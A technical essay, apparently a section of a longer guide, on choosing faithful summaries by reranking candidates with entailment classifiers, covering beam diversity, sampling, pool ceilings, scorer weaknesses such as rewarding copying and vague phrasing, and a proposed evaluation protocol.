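If real pairs of some type are rare, artificial ones can supplement them. In *TrueBrief*, Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026) have a language model replace names and other entities in a correct summary with false values, then paraphrase parts of the result while keeping its style close to the original. For test pairs, it is best to omit the paraphrasing so that the two versions still differ in one fact. Someone must also check that each edit creates an error. Gekhman and colleagues show a Falsesum example in which a fire engine "nearly swallowed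 by a sinkhole" became one "nearly swallowed by water". They did not count this as an error because the article described the sinkhole as waterlogged.

It also helps to include some pairs of faithful candidates that differ only in wording. If rewording changes the score as much as a wrong number does, the classifier will often choose a summary for its style. *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (2025) altered summaries in seven ways, including paraphrase and plainer vocabulary, and found that MiniCheck and UniEval, another scorer, had the most stable scores.

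### What an accepted candidate is worth

The value of a classifier's approval depends on how many of the candidates were faithful to begin with. Suppose a classifier accepts 90% of faithful candidates and 20% of unfaithful ones. Its balanced accuracy is 85%, better than any average in the LLM-AggreFact table. If *p* is the share of candidates that are faithful, Bayes' rule gives

P(faithful | accepted) = 0.9p / (0.9p + 0.2(1 − p))

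For 100 candidates, this works out as follows:

| Candidates | Faithful and accepted | Unfaithful and accepted | Faithful share of those accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 faithful, 50 unfaithful | 45 | 10 | 82% |
| 10 faithful, 90 unfaithful | 9 | 18 | 33% |

Suppose a classifier accepts 90% of faithful candidates and 20% of unfaithful ones. Acceptance then multiplies the odds that a candidate is faithful by 0.9/0.2, or 4.5. If half the candidates are faithful, the odds rise from 1:1 to 4.5:1. If only one in ten is faithful, they rise from 1:9 to 1:2, so two of every three accepted candidates are unfaithful, even though the classifier has the same error rates in both cases.

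Real classifiers can do much worse. The better of Hobbs and Hinson's two decision models accepted 97.4% of the faithful CNN/DailyMail summaries and 63.2% of the unfaithful ones, so acceptance multiplied the odds that a summary was faithful by only 1.5. At those rates, 61% of accepted candidates would be faithful if half of all candidates were, and 15% if a tenth were. Accepted candidates would therefore be least likely to be faithful on difficult sources, where the summariser makes the most errors.

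This calculation treats all accepted candidates the same. Ranking them by the full score can do better if the faithful ones tend to score highest, and the test on pairs measures whether they do.

### Long sources, other languages and specialist subjects

Accuracy falls somewhat as sources get longer. The same decision model had a balanced accuracy of 80.2% for sources under 200 words and 74.7% for those of 800 words or more. GauntletScore's accuracy fell from 81.0% to 77.4%. The mix of datasets also changes with length, so length may not explain the whole drop. *MiniCheck* cautions that its benchmark does not require combining evidence from widely separated parts of a source, though summaries of long reports often combine such evidence.

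The MiniCheck models were trained only on English data. For other languages, Gekhman and colleagues trained a multilingual model on entailment data and then added 100,000 TrueTeacher examples in English, French, Spanish and German. Results improved in 35 of 45 languages, and the average ROC-AUC over all examples rose from 71.6 to 75.3. The same number of examples in English alone raised it to 73.8. The test set has only about 70 examples per language, so anyone working in one of these languages still needs their own test pairs.

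*Faithful by Design* (Williams, 2026) used a small entailment classifier to score 1,800 summaries of clinical trials. Williams warned that nobody had validated such scores for the failures that matter most in healthcare: unsupported claims, selective reporting and misrepresented statistics. Selective reporting is a particular problem because a summary that mentions only the favourable results can be faithful in every sentence.

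*PlainQAFact* (2025) presents a scorer for summaries that explain medical terms to lay readers. The scorer also retrieves outside information, and on one biomedical dataset it matched human labels better than the general-purpose scorers did. Someone who knows the subject needs to label the test pairs for such summaries.

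## What selection cannot fix when the candidates are alike

A reranker can only return a summary that is already in the candidate pool. If every candidate makes the same false claim, the reranker will return a false summary even with a perfect classifier, and if every candidate is faithful, there is no hallucination to remove. Beam search tends to produce both kinds of pool because its candidates are often near copies of one another.

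### Why the candidates in a beam resemble each other

At each step, beam search keeps only the *k* most probable extensions across all the partial summaries. Suppose one partial summary has a probability of 0.60 and another has 0.05. No extension of the second can exceed 0.05, but extending the first with a word that has a probability of 0.10 gives 0.06. With a beam size of 5, five such words are enough to eliminate the second, and every candidate will then begin with the same text. Differences near the end are more likely to survive because few steps remain in which to eliminate them.

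*Diverse Beam Search* (2016) describes the usual output of beam search as "minor perturbations of a single sequence". Fan, Yu and Wang (2018) note in *Robust Neural Abstractive Summarization Systems and Evaluation against Adversarial Information* that one beam often dominates the others, leaving candidates that differ only in their last token.

Sridhar and Visser (2022), in *Improved Beam Search for Hallucination Mitigation in Abstractive Summarization*, print a striking example from XSum. According to the reference summary, the tennis player Venus Williams had been involved in a car accident that led to a man's death. A BART summariser with a beam size of 5 produced five candidates, all beginning "Tennis star Venus Williams has died in a car crash in Florida". They differ only in what follows:

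| Candidate | Ending |
|---|---|
| 1 | , police say. |
| 2 | , US police say. |
| 3 | , according to reports. |
| 4 | , according to police. |
| 5 | . |

Reranking these candidates can change only the attribution of the false claim. A classifier that accepts or rejects summaries should reject all five, and the usual tie-breaking rule would then return the most probable one. But when Sridhar and Visser used entailment scores during the search itself, none of the five resulting candidates said that Williams had died.

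They also counted the distinct words that appear in only one of two neighbouring candidates, as a measure of how much candidates vary. If the beam size was again 5, their results work out to an average of 5.7 such words per pair on XSum and 4.4 on CNN/DailyMail, where summaries are several sentences long. The Venus Williams candidates average 3.

Pang and colleagues say that their reranking step picks the best summary only "locally", because candidates from the same beam are usually similar. Their appendix shows the outputs of B1, B2 and B3 before and after reranking for two news stories, and five of the six pairs are identical. In the story about late-night television, reranking left unchanged B2's false statement that the shows would "cease taping" without an audience, when they were about to start taping without one.

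The test results suggest that such cases were common. By T5's count, 115 of B2's 150 summaries lacked the support of at least one article, but reranking changed at most 14 of the 150. So for at least 101 of the 115, none of the seven alternatives scored higher.

### The ceiling on reranking

A pool can be all faithful, all unfaithful or mixed, and the classifier's choice affects faithfulness only in mixed pools. Let *A* be the share of pools that are all faithful, *M* the share that are mixed, and *c* the rate at which the reranker picks a faithful candidate from a mixed pool. Then

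faithful share after reranking = A + M × c

No selector can achieve more than A + M. If the summariser's first choice is faithful in a share *b* of the mixed pools, reranking adds M × (c − b).

In the experiment by Falke and colleagues, 107 of 200 pools were mixed, so *M* was 0.535. BERT's net gain of 15 documents was 14 percentage points within the mixed pools but only 7.5 points overall, compared with 22.5 for a perfect selector. The next table shows the gains that the same rates of correct choice would produce with fewer mixed pools.

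| Share of mixed pools | Gain with BERT | Gain with a perfect selector |
|---|---|---|
| 53.5% (as measured) | 7.5 points | 22.5 points |
| 20% | 2.8 points | 8.4 points |
| 10% | 1.4 points | 4.2 points |

Falke and colleagues deliberately chose a summariser whose beam search produces more varied candidates, so the lower rows may be closer to what an ordinary beam allows.

The share of mixed pools depends heavily on whether the candidates make their errors independently. Suppose each of the eight candidates in a pool has a 30% chance of being faithful. If they are independent, the chance that all eight are unfaithful is 0.7⁸, or about 6%, so about 94% of pools contain a faithful candidate. If the eight are always either all faithful or all unfaithful, only 30% of pools contain one. The middle row of the table assumes two independent groups of four, with the candidates in each group either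 all faithful or all unfaithful.

| Eight candidates | All faithful | Mixed | None faithful | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Under 0.01% | 94% | 6% | 94% |
| Two groups of four | 9% | 42% | 49% | 51% |
| All alike | 30% | 0% | 70% | 30% |

A candidate picked at random would be faithful 30% of the time in all three cases. Most real beams probably fall between the last two rows.

Differences between sources also lower the ceiling, even if the candidates for each source are independent. Suppose half the sources are easy, with a 60% chance that any candidate is faithful, and the summariser always gets the other half wrong. The average is still 30%, but the ceiling is 50% no matter how many candidates the summariser generates.

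### Larger beams

The simplest remedy is to keep more candidates. Wan and colleagues ran BART with several beam sizes and used four automatic measures of faithfulness to compare the best score in each beam with the first candidate's score. The best score rose steadily with beam size, but the first candidate's score generally improved only slightly. On XSum, increasing the beam size from 2 to 10 left the first candidate's FactCC score at 23.0 and reduced its DAE error rate from 64.6% to 63.5%. The main exception was on CNN/DailyMail, where the first candidate's FactCC score rose from 76.0 to 84.2.

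The widening gap suggests that a reranker can gain more from larger beams. However, the highest of ten scores usually exceeds the highest of two even if the scores are random, so part of the increase may come from the scorers' mistakes. Pang and colleagues' results for ASM with a beam of 16 are consistent with this.

### Sampling

Sampling gives more variety because an unlikely early word can lead to a different summary. But individual samples tend to be less faithful. Wan and colleagues compared beam search with greedy decoding, which takes the most probable word at each step, and nucleus sampling, which draws each word from the smallest set of likely words whose probabilities add up to a chosen value *p*. Human raters judged 200 summaries per method on each dataset.

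| Decoding | XSum, no factual error | CNN/DailyMail, no factual error |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 45.0% | 92.5% |
| Beam search, size 10 | 43.5% | 98.0% |
| Nucleus sampling, *p* = 0.9 | 32.0% | 81.5% |

Greedy decoding and beam search differed by only three summaries on XSum, but sampling was clearly worse on both datasets. Raters also found the sampled summaries the least informative.

The loss depends on how freely the model samples. Wan and colleagues also tested PEGASUS at several values of *p*, with these error rates according to DAE:

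| Decoding | XSum | CNN/DailyMail |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search, size 10 | 66.5% | 8.2% |
| Greedy | 68.3% | 15.4% |
| Nucleus sampling, *p* = 0.5 | 70.1% | 17.3% |
| Nucleus sampling, *p* = 0.7 | 72.7% | 21.0% |
| Nucleus sampling, *p* = 0.9 | 76.2% | 28.5% |

BART's error rate on XSum is odd by comparison. It was 75% to 76% at every value of *p* from 0.1 to 0.9, although sampling at 0.1 should be almost the same as greedy decoding, which had an error rate of 65%. The *p* setting may not have taken effect. The human ratings are also of BART's summaries, so the 32.0% for XSum may reflect freer sampling than the label suggests.

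Extra variety helps reranking only if it makes up for the worse starting point. Soetedjo and colleagues provide some evidence on this, with results averaged over three summarisers. They generated pools of 16 candidates using either epsilon sampling, which excludes words below a small probability threshold, or diverse beam search, described below. The table gives FIZZ scores, with FENICE as the reranker.

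| Dataset and pool | Without reranking | After reranking | Best in the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail, sampling | 39.4 | 55.8 | 84.2 |
| CNN/DailyMail, diverse beam search | 68.4 | 68.9 | 92.7 |
| XSum, sampling | 16.9 | 28.8 | 51.1 |
| XSum, diverse beam search | 25.1 | 33.2 | 58.2 |

Reranking helped the sampled pools more than the beam pools, but the sampled pools still scored lower on both datasets. On CNN/DailyMail, they scored lower even than diverse beam search without reranking. A large gain from reranking can therefore mean just that the first summary was poor. The fair comparison is with the best summary the same model can produce without a reranker.

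### More varied beams

Diverse beam search aims for variety without random draws by dividing the beam into groups and lowering a word's score if earlier groups chose it at the same step. *Determinantal Beam Search* (2021) instead describes a method that chooses the whole set of partial outputs together, rewarding sets whose members are probable but overlap little. In machine translation, the method gave more varied sets than standard beam search with little loss in BLEU, a word-overlap score similar to ROUGE. That result does not show whether more varied sets of summaries would include more faithful ones.

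Fan and colleagues use two simpler rules in a summariser with 12 beams. First, each partial summary may contribute at most six extensions, so at least two partial summaries survive each step. Second, the system fills six of the 12 places by probability and the other six with the extensions that differ most from those already chosen, measured by how many tokens would have to change. Both rules apply during generation, when a different subject or verb can still lead to a different claim.

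All such methods can waste candidate slots on differences that do not affect faithfulness. "Police say" and "according to reports" have no words in common, but swapping one for the other did not correct the claim about Venus Williams.

### Several models, several prompts and recombined sentences

Candidates from different models may be less likely to share an error, which may be why Maynez and colleagues had some success choosing among four systems. But summaries from different recent language models may still be fairly similar. *References Matter* (2025) reports that summaries by Llama 3, Qwen 2.5, Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o were less diverse than several human-written summaries of the same documents. On one set of news articles, ROUGE-1 scores for human summaries of the same article varied by about 35 points on average, while the range across the four models was well under 20.

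A mixed pool may still help when the models use similar wording, because they may make different mistakes. But a weak model can do harm by adding unfaithful candidates that the classifier may wrongly prefer. A new model is worth adding only if it is often faithful where the others fail.

Changing the prompt, for example by asking for a different length or focus, takes fewer resources than adding a model, but there is less evidence for it. Bhatnagar, Bindal and colleagues (2026), in *Reexamining zero-shot summarization*, cite earlier work that varied the input to obtain different candidates but selected them for coherence and informativeness. Only rewording the instruction may well leave a misunderstanding of the source uncorrected.

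If each candidate has an error in a different sentence, the pool contains no faithful summary but may contain enough faithful sentences to make one. Wang, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Decoupling Generation and Selection for Budget-Constrained Faithful Summarization*, split the candidates into sentences and choose a set that covers the source, scores well for factual support and avoids repetition. They then put the chosen sentences in the order of the source passages they most resemble.

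On Multi-News, where each summary covers several articles, recombination raised Llama-3-8B's MiniCheck score from 60.5 to 83.2. On CNN/DailyMail, BART's score rose from 95.0 to 97.7, but its ROUGE-1 fell from 44.1 to 39.2. The researchers caution that the scores used for selection may be related to those used for evaluation. In a blind comparison of 100 pairs of CNN/DailyMail summaries, each judged by only one annotator, annotators preferred the recombined version in 61 cases and the original in 26. They rated the recombined version higher for consistency with the source (4.47 against 4.03 out of 5) but slightly lower for coherence.

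The method relies on the observation that supported information often recurs across candidates, while unsupported content recurs less consistently. The Venus Williams beam is a counterexample because its false claim appears in every candidate. Wang, Wang and Xu acknowledge that such systematic hallucinations limit what selection can do.

### Returning no summary

If every candidate scores below a threshold, the system can reject them all and instead pass the document to a person, try another model or show an extract from the source. This can reduce the number of false summaries readers see, though it does not make the summariser more faithful.

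Suppose each of 100 sources has a pool of nearly identical candidate summaries, all faithful in 30 pools and all unfaithful in the other 70. The classifier gives every candidate in a pool the same verdict, accepting 90% of the faithful pools and 20% of the unfaithful ones. The system then returns 27 faithful and 14 unfaithful summaries, so 66% of the returned summaries are faithful instead of 30%. But 59 sources get no summary, including three for which a faithful one was available.

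Abstaining is harder when the candidates vary. If a pool contains eight different unfaithful candidates and the classifier wrongly accepts each with an independent 20% chance, it will accept at least one 83% of the time (1 − 0.8⁸). A threshold that works for single summaries can be far too lenient for the highest-scoring of eight. The threshold needs to be set using labelled examples of the summaries the reranker chooses.

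The evaluation also has to allow for missing summaries. Sridhar and Visser, for example, assigned a low score whenever a system produced no summary, which treats abstention as a failure. An evaluation is more informative if it reports both the share of sources that received a summary and the share of those summaries that are faithful.

### Beam search in current practice

People can still use beam search with models they run themselves. Wan and colleagues used the open-source library Transformers for both beam search and sampling. Commercial services for large language models have generally let users request several samples but not run a beam search. Users cannot easily build their own beam search if the service withholds token probabilities, as GPT-6 Astra's does. Even when a model's weights are public, researchers often choose sampling. Soetedjo and colleagues, for instance, used diverse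 beam search for their three older summarisers but nucleus sampling for Llama 3.

For most current language models, then, the question is how much sampled summaries differ. Bhatnagar and colleagues generated 100 summaries per document with each of three small models, using a fixed prompt and default settings. The table gives their results for one CNN/DailyMail article. Similarity compares numerical representations of the summaries' meaning, averaged over all pairs, and has a maximum of 1.

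| Model | Similarity | Mean AlignScore | Highest minus lowest AlignScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 4 billion parameters | 0.82 | 0.48 | 0.99 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 0.66 | 0.12 | 0.78 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion parameters | 0.74 | 0.33 | 0.81 |

Gemma's summaries were the most alike, yet their AlignScores covered almost the whole range from 0 to 1. Summaries can closely resemble each other in overall meaning and still differ in a detail that decides whether the source supports them. However, some of the spread must come from AlignScore's errors, and the extremes of 100 samples are weak evidence about a pool of eight.

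Other work suggests that variety shrinks as quality improves. In *Roll the dice & look before you leap* (2025), GPT-2 models trained for summarisation wrote five summaries for each XSum and CNN/DailyMail article, and the models with higher ROUGE scores produced less varied summaries. Training the larger models to predict several tokens at once gave slightly more variety at the same quality on XSum.

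Sampled text also tends to be less varied than the text a model learned from. *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026) measures this for general text rather than summaries. In one test with the language model OLMo, 71% of two-word sequences were distinct in the training data, compared with 57% in text sampled from the model's full distribution, 53% with nucleus sampling and 32% with greedy decoding. Sampling therefore recovers much, but not all, of the variety that greedy decoding loses.

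None of these studies measures how often repeated samples from a current frontier model differ in faithfulness. If such a model is faithful on most ordinary articles, most of its candidate pools will probably contain only faithful summaries, and the pools that mix faithful and unfaithful ones will come mainly from difficult sources.

### Examining the pools before building a reranker

A small study of the candidate pools can show whether reranking is worth the effort. It needs 100 to 200 typical sources and the same summariser, prompt, decoding method and pool size as the planned system.

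1. **Measure pairwise overlap.** For each pair of candidates, count the words that appear in only one of them, and count how many distinct sentences each pool contains. Read a few dozen pools to see whether the differences affect claims or only phrasing.
2. **Measure the spread of entailment scores.** For each pool, subtract the first candidate's score from the highest score. A spread no larger than the effect of rewording a candidate means little.
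3. **Count the mixed pools.** Have people label about five candidates per source, including the summariser's first choice and the candidate with the highest entailment score. Record whether each pool is all faithful, mixed or all unfaithful, and how often the first choice is faithful in the mixed ones.

The third measurement matters most, because a pool can have low overlap and widely spread scores but contain no faithful summary. Labelling only some of the candidates will miss some mixed pools, so the count is a lower bound.

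Suppose that 60 of 100 candidate pools contain only faithful summaries, 28 contain only unfaithful ones and 12 contain both, and that the summariser's first choice is faithful in seven of the mixed pools. A perfect reranker would raise the share of faithful outputs from 67% to 72%. One that chose correctly in nine of the 12 mixed pools would raise it to 69%, a gain too small to detect without a much larger evaluation. There is far more room for improvement in the 28 pools with no faithful candidate, but that would require a better summariser, a different way of generating candidates or a decision to return nothing.

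## Checking that the chosen summaries are better

Reranking by entailment score can never lower the average entailment score, because the system returns the highest-scoring candidate from every pool. A higher score after reranking is therefore no evidence that the summaries are more faithful. Suppose 16 candidates are equally faithful and their scores differ only through normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of 0.05. The highest of the 16 scores is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so reranking would add about 0.09 to the average score without making the summaries more faithful. With 100 candidates, it would add about 0.13.

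### Why larger pools favour missed errors

Random error in the classifier's scores only makes the chosen summaries look better than they are. Factual errors that the classifier misses can make the summaries themselves worse, because a reranker picks a false candidate whenever it has the highest score in the pool. The invented example below has three kinds of candidate.

| Kind of candidate | Share of candidates | Entailment score |
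|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful, with an error that the classifier detects | 45% | 0.30 |
| Faithful | 50% | 0.90 |
| Unfaithful, with an error that the classifier misses | 5% | 0.99 |

A candidate of the last kind might repeat a source sentence almost word for word but swap subject and object. If the pool contains even one of these, the reranker will choose it or another like it. If the *n* candidates are independent, the pool contains none of them with probability 0.95ⁿ and only detected errors with probability 0.45ⁿ. The reranker therefore returns a faithful summary with probability 0.95ⁿ − 0.45ⁿ.

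| Candidates | Average score of the chosen summary | Chosen summary is faithful |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.79 | 70% |
| 4 | 0.89 | 77% |
| 8 | 0.93 | 66% |
| 16 | 0.95 | 44% |
| 64 | 0.99 | 4% |

A developer who looked only at the entailment scores would choose 64 candidates. Yet the entailment classifier is very good by ordinary standards. Its balanced accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 is 95%, well above that of any model on the LLM-AggreFact leaderboard.

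Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth. They study systems that draw *n* independent outputs from a language model and return the one with the highest score from an imperfect scorer. Their analysis converts each score to a percentile *u* between 0 and 1. The highest of *n* percentiles has the density n·uⁿ⁻¹, so if r(u) is the average true quality of outputs at percentile *u*, the average true quality of the chosen output is

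f(n) = ∫₀¹ r(u) · n·uⁿ⁻¹ du

In the example above, r(u) is 1 between 0.45 and 0.95 and 0 elsewhere, which again gives 0.95ⁿ − 0.45ⁿ. Khalaf and colleagues prove that f(n) either moves in one direction throughout or turns exactly once. The theorem allows true quality to rise steadily with *n*, even though they named it for the inevitability of reward hacking. It also guarantees at most one peak, which makes the best pool size easy to find from labelled data. In the example the peak is at about 3.7, so four candidates are best.

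In one experiment they generated 60,000 responses to a single prompt from TL;DR, a summarisation dataset, and made the score disagree with true quality only among the highest-scoring responses. As the number of candidates, *n*, increased, true quality rose and then fell. They also tried a softer rule, which picks a candidate at random but favours those with higher scores. When the score was wrong for just the top 5% of responses and there were about 50 or more candidates, the softer rule gave about 10% higher true quality than always taking the top score. They found the same rise and fall with some small reward models they had trained on noisy preference labels.

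These experiments used a large reward model as ground truth instead of human ratings of faithfulness, so they don't show where the peak lies for an entailment reranker. Candidates from one beam also resemble each other, so the curse should set in more slowly than with independent samples. The closest observation on summaries comes from Soetedjo and colleagues, who sampled up to 64 candidates and chose the one that agreed best with the others. On XSum, the average of several automatic factuality scores rose as the number of candidates increased from 4 to 32, then dropped at 64. On CNN/DailyMail, it generally kept rising. The widening gap between T5's scores and human ratings for one AgreeSum summariser would fit the same pattern.

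### Grading with a different scorer

Work on machine translation suggests that choosing with one scorer and grading with another helps less than one would hope. *Adding Chocolate to MINT* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) sampled 20 translations per sentence and used a metric to choose among them. The table gives the English–Chinese results. COMET and BLEURT are trained neural metrics, and chrF counts the character sequences that a translation shares with a human one.

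| Translation returned | COMET | BLEURT | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding, no selection | 87.2 | 72.9 | 43.2 |
| Chosen with COMET | 88.4 | 72.6 | 39.8 |
| Chosen with BLEURT | 87.1 | 74.3 | 38.9 |

Each neural metric improved only when it was used to choose the translations. In the other three language directions tested, COMET and BLEURT both improved regardless of which one was used. This agreement is weaker evidence of improvement than it seems, because the two metrics were trained on similar data and probably share mistakes. Using language models as judges also produced gains in their own ratings that other metrics did not always match. When Prometheus 2 was used to choose Chinese–English translations, its own rating rose from 3.54 to 4.06, while COMET fell by 0.8 points.

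*Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag, 2024) compared neural metric scores with human ratings of translations. Neural metrics overestimated the quality of translations selected using the same metric or other neural metrics. People rated translations selected using several metrics together higher than those selected using one.

For summaries, FIZZ is a weak check on FENICE's choices because the two work in much the same way. A grader that works differently would be better. In *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, Ramprasad and Wallace (2024) found a prompted language model, GPT-4o-mini, more robust than SummaC, AlignScore, MiniCheck and UniEval. It scored corrected summaries higher, and its scores changed little after harmless rewording. But it relied partly on what it had already learned rather than on the source. They tested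 this with ConflictBank, a dataset that includes Wikipedia articles rewritten to support false claims. With these rewritten articles as the source, the model rated a true but unsupported summary above a supported one in 3.1% of cases, compared with 0.2% for unaltered articles. Such a grader could mislead on breaking news or fiction, where the source often differs from what the model has learned.

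### Copying, saying less and hedging

A summary can get a high entailment score without being good. The easiest way is to copy from the source. Maynez and colleagues warned of this, pointing out that an article entails its own first sentence. Ramprasad and Wallace appended random source sentences to summaries with known errors. This raised the scores from SummaC, AlignScore, MiniCheck and UniEval, in many cases by at least as much as having a person correct the error.

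Empty phrases also raised the same four scores. Replacing a whole summary with the fragment "the document discusses", or with a sentence asserting that the summary matched the document, raised them by more than 0.2. Appending such a phrase to a real summary raised them by 0.10 to 0.15, about as much as a factual correction did. In one example, chosen for effect, appending a phrase of this kind to a statement about the PlayStation 4's release date raised its AlignScore from 0.33 to 0.76.

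Such weaknesses can affect reranking without any deliberate exploitation, because some candidates in a pool will copy more, contain less or be vaguer than others, and the reranker may score them higher for that reason. Shortening a summary can also raise its score. *PlainQAFact* reports that, in medical summaries for lay readers, deleting the sentences with added information raised AlignScore by 4.9% and SummaC by 1.9%. These deletions are correct under a strict definition of faithfulness, but readers may have needed some of the deleted sentences to understand the summary. Not every scorer rewards brevity, however. Soetedjo and colleagues found little or no correlation between the number of facts in a summary and its FENICE or FIZZ score.

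Vague claims are easier to support than precise ones. "The pit may close" follows from many more articles than "The pit will close in March". But an automatic rule can't treat every "may" as an evasion, because the source is sometimes tentative too.

The table shows faithful but poor summaries of the sentence "The mine's owner said on Friday that the pit may close next year", with measurements that would reveal each fault.

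| Fault | Example | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | The mine's owner said on Friday that the pit may close next year | Share of three-word sequences that also occur in the source; longest copied passage |
| Saying less | A mine's owner spoke on Friday | Words per summary; share of the source's key points that the summary includes |
| Hedging | There may be changes at a mine | Names, numbers and dates per summary; human ratings of informativeness |

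To measure coverage, someone lists the key points of each source in advance. An entailment classifier can then check whether the summary, as the premise, entails each key point, as the hypothesis. This is the reverse of the usual direction. ROUGE also falls when a summary leaves out content, but a low score on XSum is ambiguous because, as Wan and colleagues note, most of its reference summaries contain hallucinations, and a summary without them will share fewer words with its reference.

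### Four scores combined, and 200 human judgements

Automatic and human results can diverge widely, as they did when Wan and colleagues reranked beams of 10 from BART-large. Besides FactCC and DAE, their combined score included QuestEval, which generates and answers questions, and BS-Fact, which compares numerical representations of the words in the summary and the source.

Reranking with a single score tended to overfit to it, as their XSum results show. For DAE, an error rate, lower is better.

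| Score used for reranking | FactCC | DAE error rate | QuestEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.0 | 63.5% | 37.1 |
| FactCC | 41.9 | 63.5% | 37.0 |
| DAE | 23.3 | 50.8% | 37.3 |
| QuestEval | 23.1 | 60.4% | 41.2 |
| BS-Fact | 22.1 | 56.3% | 38.0 |
| All four | 40.1 | 51.5% | 40.1 |

Reranking with FactCC nearly doubled the FactCC score but left the DAE and QuestEval scores unchanged. Much of the gain probably came from summaries that FactCC wrongly accepts, though FactCC may instead detect errors that DAE and QuestEval cannot. The last row has good scores on all three metrics because all three were used to choose the summaries.

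The human ratings covered 200 articles per dataset, with three raters for each summary. The instructions counted unsupported details, such as a time of day that the article never mentions, as errors. They defined a major error as one for which a newspaper would have to print a correction. For informativeness, raters picked the best and worst of five systems' summaries. A system's score is the percentage of times they picked it as best minus the percentage they picked it as worst.

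| | XSum, before | XSum, after | CNN/DailyMail, before | CNN/DailyMail, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No error | 43.5% | 49.5% | 98.0% | 98.5% |
| Minor error | 12.0% | 14.0% | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| Major error | 44.5% | 36.5% | 0.0% | 0.5% |
| Informativeness | 1.8 | 1.0 | 8.5 | −2.8 |

On XSum, the FactCC score rose by 17 points, but the share of error-free summaries rose by only 6, with an unpaired standard error of about 5. The number of summaries with major errors fell from 89 to 73, a drop of 1.6 standard errors, which is somewhat stronger evidence of improvement. Both versions summarised the same articles, so a paired analysis might have shown whether the chosen summaries were better, but Wan and colleagues published only the totals.

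On CNN/DailyMail, reranking increased the number of error-free summaries by one in 200, but major errors also rose from zero to one. Informativeness fell by 11 points, which is roughly a little over two standard errors. Despite this drop, ROUGE-L, a version of ROUGE based on the longest shared word sequence, rose from 29.99 to 30.08. Raters agreed much less about informativeness than about errors, so the size of the loss is uncertain, but a summariser that is already 98% free of error has almost nothing to gain from reranking and may lose some content.

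Wan and colleagues also checked for copying on XSum. Their more faithful methods tended to stay closer to the article's wording, but faithfulness rose considerably more than abstractiveness fell.

### Adding agreement among samples

ConSUM, a system by Soetedjo and colleagues, scores each candidate on its consistency with the source, measured by FENICE or FIZZ, and on its agreement with other summaries from the same model. The idea is that a claim the model makes only occasionally is more likely to be invented. MENLI, an entailment-based metric, measures agreement by comparing each of the 16 candidates with 64 sampled summaries. Agreement makes up three quarters of the final score.

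The table gives FIZZ scores for systems that used FENICE for consistency. The "fine-tuned" rows average three older summarisers: BART, PEGASUS and T5.

| Dataset and pool | No reranking | Consistency only | Consistency and agreement | Best in the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail, fine-tuned, sampling | 39.4 | 55.8 | 52.4 | 84.2 |
| CNN/DailyMail, fine-tuned, diverse beam search | 68.4 | 68.9 | 65.9 | 92.7 |
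| CNN/DailyMail, Llama 3 | 25.0 | 31.1 | 28.5 | 55.7 |
| XSum, fine-tuned, sampling | 16.9 | 28.8 | 27.8 | 51.1 |
| XSum, fine-tuned, diverse beam search | 25.1 | 33.2 | 27.5 | 58.2 |
| XSum, Llama 3 | 22.1 | 27.4 | 24.4 | 50.8 |

By this measure, adding agreement made the chosen summaries worse in all six settings. The paper supports the combination mainly with MENLI scores against the human-written summaries. For sampled CNN/DailyMail summaries, MENLI's entailment score was 4.5 without reranking, 6.0 with consistency only and 10.4 with both. But the reranker also used MENLI to measure agreement, so this score favours the combined system. FIZZ instead favours the consistency-only system, because it is similar to FENICE.

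Results on CNN/DailyMail were mixed when the summaries were scored with UniEval, a general scorer that was not used to select them. Adding agreement to consistency lowered the UniEval score from 85.2 to 83.3 for sampled pools but raised it from 89.5 to 90.1 for diverse beam search and from 92.6 to 92.9 for Llama 3. UniEval's overall score also covers fluency and relevance, so it does not measure faithfulness alone.

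The chosen summaries score far below the best candidates in their pools in every setting. For Llama 3 on XSum, the combined system scored 24.4 and an oracle would have scored 50.8. Soetedjo and colleagues conclude that rerankers still have substantial room for improvement. Some of that room is illusory because the oracle takes the highest of 16 FIZZ scores, so the winner's curse inflates its result too. Finding out how many of the rejected candidates were really better would require human labels for whole pools.

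Their human study used 50 CNN/DailyMail articles and summaries from BART with diverse beam search. Three crowdworkers rated each summary from 1 to 5.

| Summary | Factuality | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|
| No reranking | 4.79 | 4.19 |
| FENICE and agreement | 4.87 | 4.30 |
| FIZZ and agreement | 4.77 | 3.99 |
| Agreement only | 4.74 | 4.31 |
| Human-written | 4.57 | 3.32 |

The best system gained 0.08 on factuality, and the other two rerankers scored slightly lower than using no reranking. With 50 articles and ratings this close to the maximum, these differences are probably noise. Nobody rated a system that used consistency alone, so the study provides no evidence about plain entailment reranking.

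The reported agreement between raters is also inflated. For each article, the researchers calculated the rank correlation between every pair of raters and kept the highest of the three, which gave an average of 0.70. Three people who ranked five summaries at random would average about 0.35 by that method.

### An evaluation protocol

The following procedure avoids most of these problems.

1. Fix the classifier, pool size and scoring formula on one set of documents and evaluate on another. Trying ten settings on the test documents and reporting the best would bring back the winner's curse.
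2. For every test document, save the summary that the system would return without reranking and the one that it returns with it. Set aside the documents where the two are identical, and record how many there are.
3. Score the remaining pairs with a grader of a different kind that played no part in choosing the summaries or setting the weights. For an entailment reranker, a prompted language model is a reasonable choice.
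4. Compare copying, length and coverage before and after reranking.
5. Show raters the source and both summaries in random order, without saying which is which. Ask whether the source supports every statement in each summary, and then which summary is more informative. Use three raters and take the majority verdict.
6. Count the documents where reranking replaced an unfaithful summary with a faithful one (improved) and those where it did the reverse (worsened). Apply a sign test to the two counts, and give the net change as a share of all test documents.

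Setting aside identical summaries saves work and reduces noise, since raters can judge the same text differently, as they must have done in the AgreeSum study. Repeating about 20 pairs with the order reversed will show how consistent the raters are.

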